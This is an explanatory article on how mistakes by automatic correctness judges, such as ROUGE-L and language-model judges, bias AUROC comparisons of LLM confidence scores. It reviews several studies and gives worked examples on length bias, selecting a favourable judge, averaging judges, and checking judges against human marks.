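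Random errors preserve the ranking of confidence scores by AUROC on average, provided that $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. Santilli and colleagues describe the observed AUROC as noisy but unbiased, but they acknowledge in their appendix that this is true only of the ranking, not the value. Random errors also shrink the gaps between scores, so sampling noise can more easily reverse their order. Two scores with true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.81 differ by 0.032 in the first worked case and by 0.020 in the second.

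### The direction of a judge's mistakes

Real judges seldom mislabel correct and incorrect answers at the same rate. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language-model judge and people both marked GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%.

With the human marks as the truth, $\alpha$ is $0.9/62.1$, or 1.4%, and $\beta$ is $10.8/37.9$, or 28.5%. If the judge's mistakes were unrelated to confidence, a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as 0.75. A lenient judge that wrongly accepted 10.8% of the answers and wrongly rejected 0.9% would agree with people equally often, but the measured AUROC would be 0.79. People considered 72% of the answers right, so the group marked wrong is smaller, and the same number of misplaced answers makes up a larger share of it.

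Someone who knows both rates can reverse the calculation:

$$\text{true AUROC} = \frac{\text{observed AUROC} - (\alpha+\beta)/2}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

To estimate the rates, people have to check both answers the judge marked right and answers it marked wrong. If the judge marks only 10% of answers wrong, a random sample of 100 contains only about ten answers for estimating $\beta$, which is usually the larger rate when most answers are right. It is therefore better to sample the two groups separately.

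The correction is valid only if labeling mistakes are unrelated to confidence, which may not be true of the legal judge's mistakes. The judge tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified. If GPT-4o was also less confident in underspecified answers, the judge's mistakes mostly affected low-confidence answers and made GPT-4o's confidence look more informative than it was.

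### When length affects both confidence and the judge

A judge's mistakes can be correlated with a model's confidence because both can depend on the length of the answer. A common confidence score is the probability a model assigns to its whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower confidence.

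Some overlap metrics also penalise length. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share. Its F1 version combines recall, the share of the reference's words in that sequence, with precision, the share of the answer's words in it. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of one sixth and an F1 of 0.29. At the common cut-off of 0.5, the full sentence counts as wrong.

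Suppose a model gives 200 answers and half are correct. Correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to be long. The judge's only mistake is to reject most of the long correct answers.

| Answers | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 50 | 0 |
| Long and right | 10 | 40 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 50 |
| Long and wrong | 0 | 50 |

One confidence score does not depend on answer length and has a true AUROC of 0.80. Another gives every short answer 0.9 and every long answer 0.6. Since length is unrelated to correctness here, the second score is no better than chance, with a true AUROC of 0.50.

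The judge's labels reverse the order of the informative score and the length score. The informative score falls to 0.71, as the formula predicts with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 40/140$. The length score rises to 0.74, because 83% of the answers marked right are short, compared with only 36% of those marked wrong. If the judge had instead rejected 40 right answers at random, it would still agree with the truth on 80% of answers and the informative score would still be 0.71, but the length score would stay at 0.50. Agreement, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in both cases, so none of them can be used to detect the reversal.

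Santilli and colleagues prove that mistakes related to confidence can change the ranking of confidence scores, but they overstate one consequence. They write that AUROC will be too high if the judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer, or less likely to reject a right one, when confidence is high. Their inequalities show only that AUROC will be higher than with random mistakes. For example, a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and prefers short answers within each group, has a true AUROC of 1. The judge in the example lowers it to 0.98, which is still well above the 0.86 for a score that also ranks answers perfectly but ignores length.

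Ielanskyi and colleagues also offer a formula for labelling mistakes that depend on the answer, but it misses much of this effect. It assumes that a mislabelled right answer is equally likely to have higher or lower confidence than a correctly labelled one. In the example, the mislabelled right answers are all long and most of the others are short, so the length score gives the mislabelled answer lower confidence in 83% of pairs and equal confidence in the rest. Their formula gives the length score an AUROC of 0.62 instead of 0.74. Their simulations closely matched the formula, but used random synthetic data that apparently included no link between labelling mistakes and confidence.

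Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove a more reassuring result in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. For a broad class of label errors that depend on the item, an algorithm that learns the best possible ranking from enough mislabelled data also learns the best ranking for the true labels. But a comparison of confidence scores needs labels that put two imperfect scores in the right order, which this result doesn't guarantee.

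### Evidence of length bias

Santilli and colleagues looked for the effect in practice by changing only the correctness function. They tested eight confidence scores on four datasets, using answers from four models with about 7 billion parameters each: Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral. The seven correctness functions included overlap metrics, metrics that compare numerical representations of meaning, and language-model judges. The researchers also used answer length alone as a confidence score, treating shorter answers as more confident.

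The ranking of the confidence scores depended on how the answers were marked. The probability of the whole answer, the average probability per token and classifiers trained to predict correctness all moved considerably in the ranking. Answer length alone was competitive with the real confidence scores under the overlap and meaning-based metrics, but ranked last when language models judged the answers.

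These results alone can't show which judge is right. If models write longer answers when they don't know, length is informative, and a judge that rejects more long answers may be correct. The team therefore collected four human marks on each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each of three datasets. The judges with the highest kappa with the human marks were Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to compare the answer with the reference, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency. On answers that all four people marked the same way, the F1 version of ROUGE-L depended strongly on length, while AlignScore separated right from wrong answers at any length.

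Models in the experiment had to answer in one brief but complete sentence, while the reference answers are often only a few words. This makes the length penalty larger than in tests where the model answers in a word or two. But earlier studies of confidence scores used metrics with this penalty, often with a standard cut-off. The best cut-off varied between datasets, and a poor one could give nearly every answer the same label.

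The recall version of ROUGE-L isn't affected by extra words, and it was the next closest to the human marks when an answer had to contain the whole reference. But it gives full marks to an answer that lists Paris, Lyon and Marseille when the question asks for the capital of France. If a model lists several candidates when it is unsure, the metric will count some of the model's least confident wrong answers as correct.

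Length may also explain why some studies disagree. In an earlier workshop paper, *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*, Santilli's team compared the methods of two studies with conflicting conclusions, one that marked answers with an overlap metric and one that used a language model. The team attributed the conflict to the effect of length on both the confidence scores and the marks.

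The evidence for language-model judges is less complete. People marked answers from only one model, and the prompted judge belongs to the same model family. The team measured how often each judge agreed with people but did not use the human marks to rank the confidence scores. Ilia and Aziz later made that comparison.

A judge can also share mistakes with a confidence score trained on its labels. Santilli and colleagues warn about using one language model for both the confidence score and the judging, but they trained one of their own classifiers on labels from Qwen2.5-72B, which also marked the test answers. If the classifier learned to predict that judge's mistakes, its AUROC would be too high. To avoid this problem, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* uses Qwen2.5-32B to label the training answers and Llama-3.1-70B to label the test answers. It claims that this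 separation rules out any dependency, but that is too strong because different language models also share mistakes.

### Picking a favourable judge

Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that overlap metrics and language-model judges often marked the same answers differently on three question-answering datasets. On two of the datasets, confidence scores ranked differently under the overlap metrics than under the judges.

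Some of the disagreement came from software. Most reference answers have only one or two words, but the standard implementation of BLEU, another overlap metric, returns zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than four words. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, returns zero if either has fewer than two. Both metrics therefore mark the answer "Paris" wrong when the reference is also "Paris". The language-model judges still ranked confidence scores more like BLEU and ROUGE-2 than like the other ROUGE metrics, so similar rankings aren't evidence that the marks are right.

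The team then measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the correctness function that most favours a particular confidence score. They counted how often each score ranked in the top three, first using an average over language-model judges and then using the function most favourable to that score.

| Confidence score | In the top three, averaged judges | In the top three, most favourable function |
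|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Average probability per token (perplexity) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Variation among sampled answers | 0% | 18.8% |
| Variation in meaning among sampled answers, adjusted for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |

Thirteen of the 14 scores gained. The least likely token's probability went from a weak score to one that finished in the top three half the time. The gains show what a determined researcher could achieve, not how biased a typical paper is, because choosing the best of many noisy results brings some gain even without systematic bias. The two columns may also cover slightly different experiments, because all the rates for averaged judges are multiples of one sixteenth, but a few of the favourable rates, including perplexity's, are not.

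The table also makes it less clear that answer length is a poor confidence score. With averaged language-model judges, length ranked in the top three 31% of the time, but it ranked last under such judges in the experiments by Santilli and colleagues. Length may reflect a model's uncertainty when the prompt doesn't restrict it, while asking for one complete sentence removes much of that variation. The judges could also be biased by length in only one of the studies. Human grades for the first set of answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

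The studies also differ on AlignScore. In one, it was among the closest to human marks, but Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it always ranked confidence scores differently from the other functions, perhaps because they used its smaller model with default settings.

### Averaging over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing AUROC separately with each of several judges and averaging the values, so that researchers can't pick a judge that gives favourable results. The judges differ in model, prompt and random sampling, each of which can change how an answer is marked. Marking all the answers in their experiments cost about $40, so expense is a small obstacle.

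With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC was as high as 0.04. This gives a margin of error of about 0.08, which is as large as many differences between confidence scores. Averaging over four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. This pattern follows mostly from the sampling method. The team drew judges at random, with replacement, from a fixed set of 14 results, and the standard deviation of an average of $n$ such draws always falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The calculation shows how quickly the average approaches the mean of those 14 results, but not how close that mean is to the true AUROC.

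Averaging AUROCs removes the effect of chance in the choice of prompt or sample, and much of a researcher's freedom to pick a judge. It also helps with random mistakes on a finite dataset, where one judge's mistakes may happen to favour one confidence score. But random mistakes still pull the average toward 0.5. If three judges each flip 10% of labels at random and half the answers are right, each gives an AUROC of 0.78 for a score whose true AUROC is 0.85, and the average is also 0.78.

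Taking a majority vote on each answer before computing AUROC would work better here than averaging the judges' separate results. If three such judges make independent mistakes, their vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the observed AUROC is 0.83. When 90% of the answers are right, voting gives 0.78 and averaging gives 0.67. The advantage is smaller if the judges share mistakes, as the frontier judges tested by Hossain and colleagues did.

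Neither method removes a bias that all the judges share. If every judge rejected the same 40 long answers in the earlier example, the worthless length score would keep its AUROC of 0.74 under both methods. Of the 16 judge configurations that Ielanskyi and colleagues list, 11 are versions of Llama 3, which also wrote many of the answers. Adding another prompt for the same model does little to correct mistakes that come from the model.

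The results on COLLIE show this kind of bias. COLLIE asks for text that meets stated constraints, and a program can check whether it does. A valid text may have nothing in common with the reference, so judges given the usual instruction to compare meanings rejected valid texts. Only the largest judges, with a prompt that presented the reference as an example, ranked confidence scores similarly to the exact check. Averaging over many judges with the usual prompt would have given a stable but wrong ranking.

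Adding more judges also can't fix faulty reference answers, because every judge compares answers with the same reference. The team examined the 15 TriviaQA questions on which the judges' marks were most divided and found obvious faults in most of them. The reference answer to a question about what the kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are types of is "(Wild) at". Another question is about who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year". Disagreement between judges helped to find these questions, but it can't reveal a wrong reference that every judge accepts.

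Tasks with an exact check don't need a judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend code, which can be checked with unit tests, and constrained text. However, the confidence score that performed best differed between question answering, code and constrained text, so the best one for code may not be the right choice for a system that answers questions.

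## Whether closer human agreement makes a better correctness judge

Most questions with free-text answers can't be checked exactly, so a researcher who compares confidence scores on them has to pick a judge of correctness. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) picked the judge whose marks agreed best with people's. It compared ROUGE-L with two language models and used ChatGPT, because ChatGPT had by far the highest F1 score. Ilia and Aziz tested whether such a judge's marks also give the same ranking of confidence scores as human marks, and found that F1 is only a rough guide to this.

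### How often researchers check a judge

Ilia and Aziz searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, from 2020 to March 2026. A keyword filter found 600 titles, and closer reading left the 67 papers mentioned earlier. They count 61 papers that relied on automatic judges, of which only 14 (23%) checked the judge against people. They couldn't identify how seven of the 61 marked answers, and without those seven the share is 26%. Of the 26 papers that used a language model as the judge, eight checked it.

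These checks mostly test the judge's marks. Even fewer papers test whether the judge leads to the right conclusion about the confidence scores.

The cut-off for counting an answer as correct also varies between papers. Surveyed papers that used ROUGE metrics required a score above 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. On one set of answers that Ilia and Aziz marked by hand, ROUGE-L was among the three best judges with a cut-off of 0.1, but only mediocre at 0.3. All of the published cut-offs would have made it a worse judge of those answers than a cut-off of 0.1.

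### Ranking the confidence scores twice

Two Llama models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, with 7 and 0.5 billion, each answered 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA. Half of the AmbigQA questions are ambiguous, and counting these as a separate dataset gives 12 settings of 100 answers each. One of the two researchers marked every answer against the reference answers, and the automatic judges marked the same answers. These judges were exact matching, overlap and meaning-based metrics at several cut-offs, and two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 8B.

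The experiment compared seven confidence scores:

- the probability of the whole answer
- the average probability per token
- entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers vary in wording
- semantic entropy, which measures how much they vary in meaning
- semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers that don't contradict the model's answer
- P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is right
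- verbalised confidence, a number the model states.

The test has four steps in each setting:

1. Compute the AUROC of every confidence score from the human marks, and rank the seven scores.
2. Replace the human marks with one judge's marks, and rank the scores again.
3. Measure how far the two rankings overlap.
4. Plot the overlap against the judge's F1.

For the third step, Ilia and Aziz use rank-biased overlap. If $O_d$ is the number of confidence scores that appear in the top $d$ of both rankings, then

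$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d \ge 1} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{O_d}{d}, \qquad p = 0.9.$$

Mistakes at the top of the ranking lower the overlap most. Swapping the best two scores lowers it by 0.1, while swapping the last two lowers it by 0.01. This weighting is appropriate because most readers of such a comparison want to know which score to use.

### What F1 predicts

The overlap varies considerably even among judges with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9, and Kendall's correlation varies similarly. But F1 is still useful. Ilia and Aziz call a judge good if its F1 is above 0.7, medium between 0.3 and 0.7, and bad below 0.3. The table averages their published results over the settings. "Best", "fourth" and "worst" refer to the ranking under human marks.

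| | Good judges | Medium judges | Bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the best score | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Change in AUROC, best score | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Change in AUROC, fourth score | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Change in AUROC, worst score | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.12 |

A random order would put the best score at rank 4 on average, so the bad judges did no better than chance. Good judges usually put the best score near the top.

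Some settings have large effects that the averages do not show. On TriviaQA with Llama 8B, verbalised confidence has an AUROC of 0.92 under human marks, which falls by an average of 0.11 under good judges. Semantic entropy, which ranks fourth at 0.76, falls by only 0.03. The lead of verbalised confidence over semantic entropy therefore shrinks from 0.16 to 0.08 under judges that most researchers would accept.

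Bad judges can also make weak scores look much better than they are. On TriviaQA with Qwen 7B, entropy is the worst of the seven scores, with an AUROC of 0.67. Bad judges raise its measured AUROC by 0.29 on average, to 0.96, and give it an average rank of 1.3.

F1 is part of the problem because it ignores the wrong answers that a judge correctly rejects. If 60% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer has an F1 of 0.75. That judge would count as good here, although AUROC can't be computed when every answer is marked correct.

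### Following one mistake through the AUROC

The larger problem, described in the first section, is that F1 ignores where a mistake falls in the confidence ranking, even though the mistake's effect depends on it. In that section's example of ten answers, the answers with confidence 0.92, 0.85 and 0.80 are wrong, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 17 of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

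Suppose a judge makes a single false negative, rejecting the right answer at 0.96. That answer had formed three pairs, one with each wrong answer, and ranked higher in all of them. Those pairs disappear because the judge now counts all four answers as wrong. The rejected answer instead forms six new pairs with the remaining right answers. Each of those should rank above it, but only the one at 0.98 does. The AUROC falls from 0.81 to 15/24, or 0.63.

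Now suppose the judge's only mistake is a false positive, accepting the wrong answer at 0.92. The seven pairs that compared this answer with right answers disappear, including three that were in the wrong order. It forms two new pairs with the wrong answers at 0.85 and 0.80, both correctly ordered because 0.92 is higher. The AUROC rises to 15/16, or 0.94.

The same kind of mistake has the opposite effect at the other end of the ranking.

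| The judge's only mistake | Pairs lost (in the correct order) | Pairs gained (in the correct order) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.81 |
| Rejects the right answer at 0.96 | 3 (3) | 6 (1) | 0.63 |
| Rejects the right answer at 0.83 | 3 (1) | 6 (6) | 0.92 |
| Accepts the wrong answer at 0.92 | 7 (4) | 2 (2) | 0.94 |
| Accepts the wrong answer at 0.80 | 7 (7) | 2 (0) | 0.63 |

The two judges that reject a right answer have the same F1, but the confidence score looks poor under one and excellent under the other. If a judge that rejects right answers also accepts wrong ones, a pair of one rejected right answer and one accepted wrong answer stays in the comparison with its order reversed.

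The table also shows why a judge's mistakes lower the AUROC of informative scores most. An informative score gives most right answers high confidence and most wrong ones low confidence, so the judge's mistakes tend to be like those in the second and last rows, which lower the AUROC. With an uninformative score, mistakes fall anywhere in the ranking, and the gains and losses roughly cancel.

Ilia and Aziz looked for these patterns in the three best judges for Llama 8B's TriviaQA answers. These were ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 8B itself, and they had similar F1 scores. ROUGE-L seemed to hurt verbalised confidence more than the language models did. GPT-5.4-mini's rejections of correct answers seemed to hurt the probability of the whole answer more than ROUGE-L's did. For semantic entropy, ROUGE-L's mistakes roughly cancelled out. Llama 8B, judging its own answers, wrongly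 accepted some to which it had given a high average probability per token, which favoured that confidence score.

These readings come from looking at scatter plots, without a measured effect for each group of mistakes. If half of 100 answers are right, a judge with an F1 near 0.9 makes only about ten mistakes, so a few answers can create an apparent pattern. The general mechanism is certain because it follows from the definition of AUROC, but it is much less certain which judge hurts which score.

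### How much of the effect is noise

*Variability Need Not Imply Error* had already stated that informative scores are harmed more, which Ilia and Aziz present as a new discovery. The greater harm also follows from the formula for random mistakes in the previous section. Such mistakes shrink every score's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the score furthest from 0.5 loses the most. Ielanskyi and colleagues' claim that random noise affects all methods equally is true of the factor but not of the points lost.

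The good judges on TriviaQA with Llama 8B reduced verbalised confidence's distance from 0.5 by about a quarter. Random mistakes with the same effect would also have lowered the result for semantic entropy by 0.07 and for the worst score by 0.05, but the actual drops were 0.03 and 0.07. Random mistakes could therefore explain much of the loss in the best-known example, though not exactly how it was divided among the scores.

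Selecting the best and worst scores adds to the pattern. The best of seven scores on 100 answers is partly due to luck with those answers and marks, so almost any other set of marks will tend to lower it. The worst score will tend to rise for the same reason.

Neither explanation accounts for the large gains under bad judges. Random mistakes can't raise an AUROC above its true value unless the judge is worse than chance. The published results suggest that the kind of confidence score matters as well as its quality. In three of the 12 settings, the best score under human marks was one of the two based on the answer's probability, and bad judges raised its AUROC by 0.10 on average. In the other nine, the best score was verbalised confidence, P(True) or semantic confidence, and bad judges lowered its AUROC by 0.20 on average. Bad judges such as exact matching accept only answers worded like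 the reference, which are usually short, so the length effect is a likely cause. It would also raise entropy's AUROC, since ten samples of a one-word answer are more likely to be identical than ten samples of a sentence.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a similar difference between overlap metrics and a language-model judge. For Mistral's answers on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the AUROC of perplexity (a form of average probability per token) was 45.9% lower under the language-model judge than under ROUGE. The AUROC of semantic entropy changed much less. Across all the confidence scores tested, the AUROC values under the two marking methods correlated at only 0.55. The researchers had checked the judge against people, but some of the gap could still come from the judge's mistakes.

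### Why better-aligned judges can still help

Santilli and colleagues concluded that judges that agree closely with human marks are the safer choice, because the three judges with the highest human agreement ranked confidence scores more consistently. This seems to conflict with the spread that Ilia and Aziz found among judges with high F1, but both findings can be right. Higher agreement limits how much a judge's mistakes can distort the results, but the actual distortion also depends on which answers it misjudges.

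Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right and a confidence score has a true AUROC of 0.85. One mistake by the judge can move the AUROC by at most about 0.02 in either direction, so two mistakes do little harm. A judge with 15 mistakes, split almost evenly between false positives and false negatives, has an F1 of 0.85. Those mistakes could lower the AUROC by more than 0.25 in the worst case, or they could cancel out and leave it unchanged. A higher F1 narrows the range of possible outcomes, so replacing a bad judge with a good one usually helps, but raising F1 from 0.82 to 0.87 may make the ranking worse.

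Santilli and colleagues averaged AUROCs over four datasets and four models, which smooths out mistakes that favour different scores in different settings. They compared the judges' rankings with one another, which would not have revealed a bias common to all three. Ilia and Aziz instead compared each judge with human marks in one setting at a time, where chance has more influence.

Agreement is an even weaker guide when the task is to rank models by accuracy. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had people and automatic judges mark nine models' answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. One judge checked only whether the answer contained a reference answer. Its chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.64, compared with the high 0.80s for the best language-model judges. But its ranking of the nine models had a 0.99 correlation with the human ranking. That correlation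 matched GPT-4 Turbo's and was higher than those of the Llama judges that agreed most with people.

That judge's bias was fairly consistent across models, so it changed their measured accuracy more than their ranking. The models also ranged from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, which makes them easy to rank. Consistency across models helps less when testing confidence scores, because the AUROC compares answers from the same model. A judge that rejects one in ten right answers from every model may leave the ranking intact and still distort the AUROC badly, if it rejects the answers each model was most confident about.

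### How far the results reach

The human ranking used as the standard is itself uncertain. With 100 answers, half of them right, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.09. On the ambiguous questions with Qwen 7B, the best score had an AUROC of 0.68 and the fourth-best 0.65. If a judge reverses the order of two such scores, its overlap with the human ranking falls, even though a new set of questions might reverse them too. Such swaps probably explain some of the spread among judges with high F1.

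Ilia and Aziz repeatedly drew 20 questions from each setting and found similar patterns. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few questions, but every draw reuses the same answers and marks. In two settings, the second researcher also marked the answers. The two researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on ambiguous questions, and the results were similar with either set of marks. Only one person marked the answers in the other ten settings.

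The marking rules also affect the F1 scores. Human markers counted an answer as right if it contained one of the reference answers, and they normally didn't have to check any extra claims. This rule suits a lenient overlap metric, which may be why ROUGE-L did so well with a cut-off of 0.1. A rule that penalised false additions could change which judges score well.

All the answers were short, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. Longer answers can mix right and wrong claims, so judges may make more mistakes on them. Stronger models give fewer wrong answers, which makes the same rate of judging mistakes more damaging. The experiment may therefore understate the problem for current systems. It also provides little evidence about how to choose between two modern language-model judges, since it included only two, one of them small.

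### Checking a judge inside the test it will serve

Ilia and Aziz advise researchers to check a judge on the task they will use it for. For a comparison of confidence scores, this means computing the AUROCs on a sample of answers, once from human marks and once from the judge's, and comparing both the values and the ranking. The result applies only to that dataset, that model, those confidence scores and that way of measuring them, so citing a paper that checked the same judge elsewhere is not a substitute. On TriviaQA, the researchers repeated the comparison with coverage at 20% risk and with risk at 80% coverage, and the better confidence scores again tended to lose more.

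This takes little more work than the usual check. *Why Don't You Know?* had one person mark 50 answers for each model and question type. Ilia and Aziz used 100 per setting, or 1,200 marks for the whole experiment, plus 200 from the second researcher. The marks apply to the answers themselves, so the same set can test any number of judges, cut-offs and confidence scores, and only a new model or dataset requires new marks.

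They say that even relatively few marks are enough to distinguish judges by how well they reproduce human marks. They estimate this with a statistical model that gives a range for each judge's F1. If one person marked an answer right, the model starts with a 75% chance that it is right, which the automatic judges' marks can then change. Judges that share mistakes could therefore make one another look better, as in the Dawid–Skene model.

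Ranking confidence scores takes more marks. Halving the 0.09 margin would take about 400 per setting. A researcher who tries many judges and cut-offs should choose among them on part of the sample and test the choice on the rest, since whichever does best on 100 answers will have been partly lucky. Once people have marked 400 answers, the researcher can use those marks to rank the confidence scores without a judge. The judge is then worth using only if the researcher wants many more answers marked from the same model and dataset.
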